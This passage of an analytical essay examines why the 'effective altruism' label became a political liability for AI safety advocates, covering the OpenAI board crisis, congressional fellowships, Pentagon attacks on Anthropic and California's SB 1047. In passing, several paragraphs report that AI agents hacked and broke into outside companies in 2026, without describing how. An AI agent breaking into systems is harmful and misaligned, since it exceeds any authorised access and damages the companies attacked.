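After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. It found that the board had acted because it lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the review had found the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024).

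OpenAI did not publish the full findings, and it had a commercial interest in announcing that the board had not fired its chief executive over unsafe products. It had much less interest in vindicating the directors it had just replaced, so the finding that their statement was accurate is more persuasive than the other findings.

Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had misinformed it about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had told directors of "psychological abuse" and given them screenshots to support their claims that he lied and manipulated people.

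Toner told much the same story two years later, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the company's founding mission, and the firing came up as evidence of Altman's character. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's video testimony that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

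Toner would naturally prefer people to think she had acted over honesty, not ideology. It is harder to suspect Sutskever and Murati of this, since they had no known ties to the movement and both ended up supporting Altman's return. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, contains the most detailed account of how the firing came about. Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo, whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs" and turning them against one another. He thought D'Angelo had most likely asked for the memo. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

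Sutskever wanted the board to fire Altman and had been considering it for at least a year. He said he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures of 2023 created that majority. He confirmed the main points at the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati's recorded testimony agreed with the memo. She had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

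Altman denied being dishonest. Quartz (2026) reported that he called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification for it. The case against him also had weaknesses. Sutskever admitted that he had believed what Murati told him without checking it with the others involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The trial didn't settle whether the board had been right to fire Altman. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims were about OpenAI's turn towards profit. The directors may have been unfair to Altman, but on the evidence, they were acting on complaints from his own senior staff that he had lied.

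### What counts in favour of the blame

Some of the alleged lying was about safety. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about a colleague's opinion on GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed new models. Sutskever testified that, in hindsight, he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed sending the model through that review. McCauley testified that the OpenAI board's oversight of the company was in doubt at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". According to the journalist Karen Hao's reporting, repeated in Fortune (2025), Sutskever said Altman was not the person who "should have the finger on the button for AGI", meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. Murati had told staff that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI either.

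Beliefs about AI risk probably affected the board's vote, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone will be much more alarmed by an untrustworthy chief executive than someone who thinks AI is a useful office product. But many people, including Sutskever, hold such beliefs without being effective altruists.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, tried to draw a more specific connection at the deposition. She asked Sutskever whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Open Philanthropy was associated with Holden Karnofsky, whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and whether Daniela and her brother Dario were at Anthropic. Sutskever's lawyer objected that this was a waste of time. Sutskever then described a proposal, made the weekend after the firing, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic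 or the reverse. He recalled that she was the most supportive of the directors and that he was very unhappy about the proposal. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

He also recalled a meeting where OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

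Toner's reply is the best evidence for Khosla's view of her, and it understandably horrified people with shares in the company. But OpenAI's stated mission was for advanced AI to benefit humanity, and a director of the nonprofit was supposed to put that ahead of the company's survival. Sutskever thought she was definitely wrong at the time, but he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission. He also said the merger was proposed after the firing, when a board in danger of losing its staff had ordinary reasons to look for new management. The proposal suggests that Toner thought well of Anthropic, which her paper had already made clear, but it is poor evidence that she voted to remove Altman for Anthropic's benefit.

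### D'Angelo's vote

In 2025 an AI safety researcher cited D'Angelo as a reason to reject the story of an effective altruist coup. As far as the researcher knew, D'Angelo was neither an effective altruist nor an AI safety person, yet he voted to remove Altman, and the others could not have done it without him. Two of the six directors were certain to object, so all four remaining votes were necessary. Sutskever's testimony strengthens the argument because it suggests that D'Angelo did more than go along with the others, and probably asked for the memo. Toner named Sutskever's approach to her as a starting point. An effective altruist plot would therefore have depended on two outsiders, Sutskever to supply the evidence and D'Angelo to ask for it. D'Angelo's vote doesn't rule out the possibility that Toner and McCauley had further motives.

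Another participant replied that the original reasons had stopped mattering within days. This person argued that nearly all the alleged misconduct involved breaking safety rules, and that both sides soon treated the dispute as a referendum on effective altruism and AI safety. The board had even chosen Shear, whom the participant described as a rationalist, to replace Altman. The participant thought this was almost certainly why Murati and Sutskever changed sides.

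Ortutay and O'Brien reported that Sutskever gave a different reason for changing his mind, testifying that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The participant was also wrong to say that the complaints were nearly all about safety, since the memo discussed at length how Altman had allegedly set executives against each other. But many outsiders did see the crisis more or less as a referendum, and the label's reputation depended on them. In December 2023, an AI safety advocate trying to persuade an investor had to reckon with what the investor believed about the board, and WilmerHale's findings did not come out for another three months.

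### Who gave the crisis as a reason

Hardly any AI safety advocates seem to have said publicly that the OpenAI crisis made them drop the effective altruist label. Reardon blamed FTX in an essay on EA adjacency, and in a survey that Moss, Elsey and Sleegers ran within weeks of the crisis, far fewer people traced their dissatisfaction with the community to OpenAI than to FTX.

The researcher who defended the board said that people in Silicon Valley's AI industry have negative associations with effective altruism, partly because of Bankman-Fried and partly because they believe it was behind the "coup". That is a good reason for someone in the industry to be careful with the name, but the researcher was reporting what other people think and did not claim to have dropped the label because of it. The other person in the exchange thought the problem was exaggerated, and mentioned a friend, until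 recently at OpenAI, who thought well of his involvement in the movement.

Journalists were much more willing to say that the crisis had driven people away. Semafor ran a headline saying the whole AI industry was turning against effective altruism, and the Journal wrote of "another blow", but both were describing damage to the movement as seen from outside. The executives on OpenAI's Slack channel had wanted distance from effective altruism before the firing, to protect the company from the movement.

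The crisis may have had an effect even though there are few first-person statements saying so. People inclined to hide the connection may already have done so after FTX. The crisis is also an awkward reason to give. An advocate who believes the board acted over honesty would be giving up the name because of a false accusation, while one who believes it acted out of ideology would have to say so about colleagues. Giving up the name also wouldn't have prevented questions like those Eddy asked in 2025, which were about Toner's link to a funder and the marriage of a man associated with it, not about what Toner called herself.

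## Why did the label become a liability in Washington and Sacramento?

Effective altruism had a political problem in Washington five weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman. On 13 October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of people who worked on AI in Congress. The critics then were mostly academics and ethics watchdogs, who feared that effective altruists were helping the big AI companies. But by September 2026 the Pentagon and the president's advisers were attacking the movement because they thought it was holding American AI back.

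### Who paid the fellows

The staff came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that, according to Politico, Open Philanthropy "effectively created in 2022". Few congressional offices employ anyone who understands AI, and a 1970 law lets outside nonprofits pay specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. By October 2023, more than a dozen AI fellows were working in Senate offices, agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three other senators for AI legislation, who each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI companies.

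Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He thought congressional fellows should not work on any issue where their funder wants a particular policy, and this funder also had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to how the money was routed. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a supposedly independent foundation.

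Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was more worried that the fellows would get Congress to spend its time on extinction and neglect the bias, misinformation and privacy problems that AI was already causing. She also thought a licensing system would suit the few companies big enough to get a licence.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said his organisation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. But in a document last revised in August 2022, Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as open to people who shared its concern with global catastrophes, though it also promised ideological diversity and asked for no particular worldview.

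There were also reasons to doubt the theory about protecting big companies. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the firms that build them without affecting smaller ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners".

In the replies Politico quoted, people from Horizon, Open Philanthropy and the think tanks it funded talked about money and independence and did not mention effective altruism. But Politico had introduced effective altruism as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried", so its readers read about the fellows and Bankman-Fried in the same article.

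Some of the network's habits made things worse. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, emailed a licensing proposal to several members of a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND explained that the draft wasn't final, which is an ordinary reason, but it is hard to get people to consider it once a reporter has the email. Within days Fortune (2023) told readers of its AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

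### Strange people from California

Politico returned to the subject in December with *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), which was more about effective altruists' social habits than their funding. Its sources described young effective altruists who shared a group house in Northwest Washington and had brought polyamory from the Bay Area. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, called the movement a cult and said its members could be recognized because they went by three initials, like SBF. These remarks are poor evidence about the movement, but they show how the label sounded to people who had worked in Washington for decades.

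Two Democrats in Congress had more serious doubts. Senator Cory Booker noted that the tech world did not often select for the diversity of America, and said the AI already sorting people's CVs was a more urgent worry for him than a "Terminator nightmare". Representative Ted Lieu thought the people warning of extinction were sincere, but wondered why so few of them ever asked him to regulate facial recognition. Both men took AI's harms seriously and were natural allies for AI safety advocates, but they had started to associate AI safety with a particular kind of person and a particular list of concerns.

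Several critics would speak only anonymously, because groups linked to effective altruism funded their employers or might fund them later. One called the movement's arrival "an epic infiltration". Readers cannot check anonymous complaints, but the critics' fear shows that, in a small field with one very large donor, people who disagreed with the donor felt they could not say so under their own names.

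The article's only first-person account of giving up a name is about "AI safety" rather than "effective altruist". Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of complex systems at Delft University of Technology, had first met effective altruists at Berkeley ten years earlier. He no longer wanted to use the term "AI safety" for his own work because they had come to dominate the field. "It's a tainted word now," he said, and he preferred "systems safety". His reaction gave anyone who wanted to keep "AI safety" usable in Washington a reason to separate it from effective altruism.

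Not everyone in Washington was hostile. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, credited effective altruists with starting to build a policy network on AI's existential risks nearly ten years earlier, when nobody was paying attention to the subject. He thought the activists who accused them of distracting Congress were themselves the product of enormous donations.

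The network had worked mainly through fellowships and research until late 2023, when the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy each registered their first lobbyists. Between October and December the two groups' lobbying bills came to almost $100,000 apiece, Brendan Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. That was a small sum by the technology industry's standards, but critics could now describe the safety groups as lobbyists with billionaire backers.

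### An appointment at the AI Safety Institute

In March 2024 the label became an argument against hiring Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. VentureBeat reported that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, wanted to bring him into the new US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency known for careful measurement. According to the report, NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign because they feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity.

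VentureBeat's story relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether those sources worked at NIST, how many people had threatened to leave, or who those people were. One source complained that officials had rushed Christiano's hiring through without telling anyone. But nobody in the article claimed that he couldn't do the work. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called him "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's tasks, such as judging whether AI could help someone build chemical or biological weapons. Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists, who were used to measuring real things and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks.

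Raimondo appointed Christiano despite the objection. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists him as head of AI safety from 16 April, alongside officials with quite different backgrounds. The objection still showed other AI safety people who hoped for government jobs that a connection to the movement could become a news story before they started work.

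### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and wanted AI companies to build as fast as possible. That November David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the president's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had paid to frighten them. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced Sacks's argument to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI's existential risk. By her count, a few donors connected with effective altruism had given more than $1 billion to the cause, and Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest. She concluded that the movement was "top down" rather than "grassroots".

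Weiss-Blatt had a point about the funding, which does come largely from a handful of people. Sacks went much further, citing polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and blaming "propaganda money" for the American figure. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grants, since the two countries could differ for many other reasons, including what their governments allow people to say about AI.

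Matthew Adelstein, a student with a popular newsletter on effective altruism, made a better objection to Sacks. He told Roytburg that most Americans who worry about AI worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the issues the billionaires pay people to talk about. If donors had manufactured public opinion, the public would probably share their fears. Adelstein also thought the donors' wealth had no bearing on whether the risk was real. Open Philanthropy told Fortune that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and was optimistic about technology, again without mentioning effective altruism by name.

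The Washington Examiner revived the old story about the fellows that month in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The new headline began with the movement's name, whereas the 2023 headline had called the fellows' backers "billionaires". The evidence had changed less than the headline, since the article reused Stretton's remark about conflicts of interest and Horizon's two-year-old defence.

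### Hegseth and Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used "effective altruism" as an insult in a contract dispute with Anthropic. He wrote on X that the company had hidden behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong-arm" the American military, and later in the post he wrote of Anthropic's "defective altruism". *Department of War*, a forum thread named after the administration's new title for the Defense Department, reproduces the post.

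The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Hegseth wanted access for every lawful purpose. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons as the two exceptions the company had asked for. Neither objection depends on effective altruism. Civil libertarians on the right and left have opposed domestic surveillance for decades, and many soldiers are uneasy about weapons that choose their own targets.

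Hegseth nevertheless invoked effective altruism. Refusing to help spy on Americans can make a company look principled, so it helped his argument to portray Anthropic as disloyal for putting a Californian philosophy "above American lives." The attack didn't depend on Anthropic using the label, since its leaders deny being effective altruists.

### September 2026

In September 2026 the administration turned its attention from one company to the movement itself. Several heads of AI companies had called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies that summer. President Trump answered that the danger was a hoax, and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, as Scribner reported.

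On 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist over the Pentagon. The caption was "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). The next day, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an effort to cast effective altruists "as the enemy".

A memo went around the White House the following week. Axios obtained it, and *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes it. According to Curi and Caputo, the memo was written by a Trump political adviser who doesn't work at the White House, though later press reports called it a White House memo. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and possible machine minds over Americans. The adviser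 also wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built its network, and called their family and professional connections "The Anthropic knot".

The memo's line about shrimp is unfair. Some effective altruists do work on the welfare of farmed shrimp, and most think that a foreigner's life counts as much as a fellow citizen's, but the memo changed "as much as" to "over". A reader sympathetic to effective altruism would call that a lie, though its author could reply that a donor who compares lives saved per dollar usually sends the money abroad. These views have nothing to do with AI safety policy, but an advocate could spend the first ten minutes of a meeting with a Republican senator talking about shrimp when they wanted to discuss incident reporting.

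The rest of the memo relied on association, bringing up abortion, veganism, civil rights for digital minds and Bankman-Fried without directly connecting the social issues to Dario Amodei. A senior official told Axios that the White House had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump when Anthropic staff asked about one months earlier, because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

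Effective altruism was an easy political target. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left. Three quarters were white, more than two thirds were men, and the average age was 32. Nolan and Forlini argue that opponents of regulation were attacking the movement to discredit wider worries about AI before Congress could legislate on them.

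If that was the plan, the early signs were bad. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and report that feeling against AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The campaign may not have caused the growth, since agents breaking into companies would alarm people whatever the Pentagon posted. The poll also doesn't show what those Americans thought of effective altruism. The campaign may have failed with the public and still made the name unusable in Republican offices, where a lobbyist for an AI bill needs it to be harmless.

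The label wasn't much safer in Democratic offices. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous and that their claims about AI safety were "bullshit". From further left, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) attacked the movement as a justification for the "antisocial oligarchy" that rich men in Silicon Valley wanted to build. Trump's allies called effective altruists enemies of the AI industry in the same weeks that The New Republic called them the industry's philosophers. An advocate who needs votes from both parties would have to rebut both descriptions or avoid the label.

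### SB 1047 and its sponsors

California had this argument in 2024 over a bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it that February. The final version covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a scale hardly any model had reached.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure it could fully shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm". The bill's examples included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every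 year, and the state attorney general could have sued.

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it and often help to write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Encode Justice, now called Encode, was a youth group that started in 2020 by campaigning against using algorithms to decide who gets bail. Economic Security Action California worked on guaranteed income and corporate power. Two of the three therefore had roots in work on the kind of present-day harm that Raji and Booker accused effective altruists of ignoring.

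Opponents concentrated on the Center for AI Safety, which had taken nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Writing in the libertarian magazine Reason and the technology publication Pirate Wires, they argued that the center had effectively drafted the bill, and that Wiener was listening to a small sect instead of the technology workers he represented. They added that effective altruists had known him for years through campaigns to build more housing. In their view, the bill was based on science fiction and had reached the legislature because the people who believed it were the first to approach lawmakers.

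When supporters talked about bioterrorism and power grids instead of superintelligence, opponents also said they were effective altruists in disguise. This put the sponsors in an awkward position, because even talking like ordinary lobbyists seemed to confirm the charge.

The sponsors mostly avoided arguing about the movement. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety, said the center had set up the Action Fund because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help that a research charity could not easily give. Wiener defended the bill itself, saying it would have the largest companies carry out safety tests they had already promised to do. These were reasonable replies to the charge of secret influence, but they did nothing to change what people thought of effective altruism, and probably weren't meant to.

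It is hard to show that the effective altruist label did much damage to California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would hurt university researchers and people who share their models openly. Neither objection depended on a connection to effective altruism. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, saying that it regulated models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. His veto message didn't mention the movement. The label did give opponents a way to question the motives of the bill's supporters, which is useful for persuading people who won't read the bill itself.

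### After the veto

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't forbid anyone to release a model. Encode and Economic Security Action California were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund.

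Questions about hidden backers came up in this fight too, although the most prominent concerned Elon Musk. While Musk was suing OpenAI, the company subpoenaed Encode and Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, asking about the group's funders and its contacts with Musk. Calvin said there had been none. A sponsor could therefore distance itself somewhat from effective altruism and still be suspected of having a different billionaire as a hidden backer.

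Encode faced the original suspicion in October 2026. That July, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, had helped to organise. It asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for a student newspaper at Stanford, presented the letter as a premeditated effort by effective altruists.

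Wang's evidence is uneven. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, clearly had a place in the effective altruism community: he has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016 and later worked for a funder close to it. Wang links his colleague Steven Adler to the movement because Adler once worked for an institute whose founder studies the causes of progress, and gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds, indirectly, from Anthropic. The EA Forum lists progress researchers as a neighbouring community. Wang includes Encode because of its donors. None of this explains why 1,300 people signed. Many of them had just watched their industry's agents break into another company.

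Lieu's change of position is evidence against the theory that effective altruists manufactured the alarm. He was noncommittal in 2023, when a campaigner cornered him at a film screening on Capitol Hill and urged him to restrict open-source models. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, he introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and said the danger was "no longer theoretical". Wang points out that Anthropic is a leading source of contributions to Lieu's campaign, but the break-in is enough to explain the timing, and it is the reason Lieu gave.

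### What advocates said about the name

Policy organisations have said much less about the label than their critics have. Horizon defended its independence, and the sponsors of SB 1047 defended their bill. If a lobbyist said publicly that a group avoids the words "effective altruism" because they lose votes, opponents could quote the statement against the group, so one would expect silence whether or not that was the reason.

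Campaigners who want mass support have been more open. An organiser at PauseAI explained in a forum discussion why the group should not count as part of effective altruism. The organiser still identified with the movement's principles and had come to the work through them, but described PauseAI as a coalition for anyone who wanted a pause, for any reason. Its supporters included artists who felt robbed, people afraid for their jobs and people who simply distrusted AI companies. The organiser said effective altruists would regard all of these as the wrong reasons.

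Another participant was "extremely surprised" to hear this. PauseAI's supporters promoted it on the effective altruism movement's forum, a founder had a background in effective altruism, and many effective altruists share its goal. The participant reasoned that if effective altruists who put animals first still count as members, so should people who want a pause. This argument was about where PauseAI came from, while the organiser had been describing whom it needed to attract.

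A third person in the discussion worried about astroturfing, or passing off a funded campaign as a spontaneous one. This person argued that far more people oppose AI over jobs or democracy than over extinction, and that too much visible influence from effective altruists could give all of this opposition "the odor of astroturf". Weiss-Blatt, on the opposing side, makes the same charge. The risk is a reason to keep the label away from a campaign even if nobody thinks badly of effective altruism.

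AI safety groups have been building wider coalitions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that labour unions and a conservative think tank had signed a declaration promoted by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The declaration's priorities included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable, and the new allies didn't necessarily share the AI safety movement's worst fears. Campaigners therefore have good reason to make clear that signing such a statement doesn't mean joining effective altruism, a philosophy movement from Oxford.

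Critics can use the same report, because the institute had also funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety. The industry's side pays for persuasion too. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by a group that campaigns against AI companies, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most did not disclose it, but one post was an advertisement that named a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Both sides were spending money on public opinion, but only the safety side had a widely known name that opponents could attach to everything it paid for.

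Leaders of effective altruism's own institutions drew the opposite lesson from the autumn's attacks. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret and that it should explain them better, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He saw an opportunity, since "people are curious to learn about us now". He also objected to equating the movement with AI safety, because for many years it had given much more money to global health than to AI. Robinson's job is to interest people in effective altruism, and even hostile attention can help him do that, but someone trying to get an AI bill through a committee gains nothing when a senator becomes curious about the movement's other causes, such as shrimp welfare.

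## Who says the label never fit them, and does the record agree?

In March 2025, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism." In February 2026, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind effective altruism. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had also told the press by then that he was not an effective altruist, and a critic accused the founders of the Future of Life Institute of denying that they were effective altruists. All of them had some connection to the movement, so people called them evasive.

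Whether the record contradicts these people depends on what each of them denied. An old blog post can refute "I was never an effective altruist", but not "I no longer am one". Someone who never joined the movement may still know a great deal about it, so "I was never a member" can be true even when "I know little about it" is false.

### What Anthropic's president told Wired

In the March 2025 Wired article, Amodei said, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism." She added that she didn't "identify with that terminology" and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, said she had met effective altruists there, but that it was "not a theme of the organization or anything". Wired noted alongside these answers that Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, and that Askell used to be married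 to William MacAskill. The following month, Reardon used the two women's answers as his examples when he wrote about FTX trauma.

Karnofsky had also just become Daniela Amodei's colleague. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he had joined in January to work on the company's safety policy, and that the company had not announced the hire. He had once been roommates with Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and Anthropic's chief executive, and he and Daniela had also lived with Dario while they were engaged.

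Her claim not to be "the expert" is hard to take at face value. In a long argument on the EA Forum, one member guessed that she would easily beat him in a quiz on effective altruism. He had also found the couple's wedding page from October 2017, which she seems to have written. It said "We are both excited about effective altruism" and defined the term almost exactly as the movement does, as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible. Someone replied that marrying an expert doesn't make a person one, which is true but doesn't explain the wedding page. Perhaps she meant that her husband was the person to ask, since hardly anyone is an expert compared with him. But most Wired readers would have concluded that she knew little about effective altruism, which is very hard to believe given the wedding page.

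By contrast, no document can refute her statement that she didn't identify with the term, because it describes how she saw herself in 2025. Someone can be excited about a movement in 2017 and less enthusiastic eight years later, and the page doesn't show that she ever called herself an effective altruist.

Her defenders justified "outdated" by pointing out that many of the ties people cited were more than ten years old, from a time when effective altruism was a rather different idea with a much smaller community. She may have sincerely felt that the thing she had liked was gone. One commenter suspected instead that early enthusiasts think the original was good and the people on the forum now are lame. Both explanations are guesses. If she meant that people had stopped using the term, she was wrong, since the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was then a trustee of her own company.

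Several people disliked seeing a wedding page used as evidence. One said it would be a low blow in any circle they had been part of, including corporate ones. A participant who hires for leadership jobs in the movement said a fair number of candidates had declined because they didn't want people criticising their personal lives on the forum. Others answered that a page for hundreds of guests, which nobody had tried to hide, was not very private, and that an AI executive's opinion of effective altruism is a matter of public interest. The second side has the better case, because the critics were checking something she had chosen to tell a magazine, and her marriage bore on what she knew.

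### How close the company was

The post that began the argument accused Anthropic of not being "consistently candid", the phrase OpenAI's board had used about Altman. Its writer objected that the Amodeis' answers suggested there were no strong ties to effective altruism, when many were easy to find online. The writer had no objection to the Amodeis rejecting the label, or to the company not presenting itself as an effective altruist organisation.

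Some of the ties were to the movement's ideas. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. He also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. His sister Daniela once said on a podcast that he was "a very early GiveWell fan", in about 2007 or 2008, before the movement had a name. Anthropic's first stated value, which a longtermist could have written, was to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". The company had also hired someone to work on the welfare of AI models, a subject that few people outside effective altruism discussed at the time.

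Dario and Anthropic also had ties to the community. Dario had lived in a group house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano while he and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the ordinary shareholders that can in theory have considerable control over the company. In March 2025 the trust's members were Zachary Robinson of CEA, Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long supported.

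Three of the movement's largest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were also early investors. Investors expect a return, so this is weaker evidence of shared beliefs than a grant would be. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, had already sold its stake, for $884 million in 2024, according to Mathews and Goldman, and the money went towards repaying its customers.

A member who thought Amodei and Askell had been honest replied that many people who signed the pledge early don't consider themselves effective altruists, and mentioned another of the first fifty signatories, who says the movement got too stupid for him years ago. The member also argued that giving to charity is hardly unique to the movement, that Bahl had worked in global health since before effective altruism existed, and that a charity with Catholic donors isn't necessarily Catholic. After looking into that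 last point, the member conceded that the link was stronger than it had first appeared, because Open Philanthropy seemed to have been Evidence Action's main source of money for many years.

This defender thought the critics were confusing wanting to do good with belonging to a particular social community, and that the two women had denied only belonging. But several critics had never minded the denial of membership. One said he would have been just as annoyed if they had played down another important part of their past unrelated to effective altruism.

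The most useful reply came from an Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did too. The employee considered Anthropic "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large company, though vastly less so than an actual effective altruist organisation. The employee would not have made the statements quoted in Wired and thought that, in isolation, they gave "a pretty misleading picture". But the employee had some sympathy for anyone facing a journalist who has searched their old statements for the most damaging ones, and pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists.

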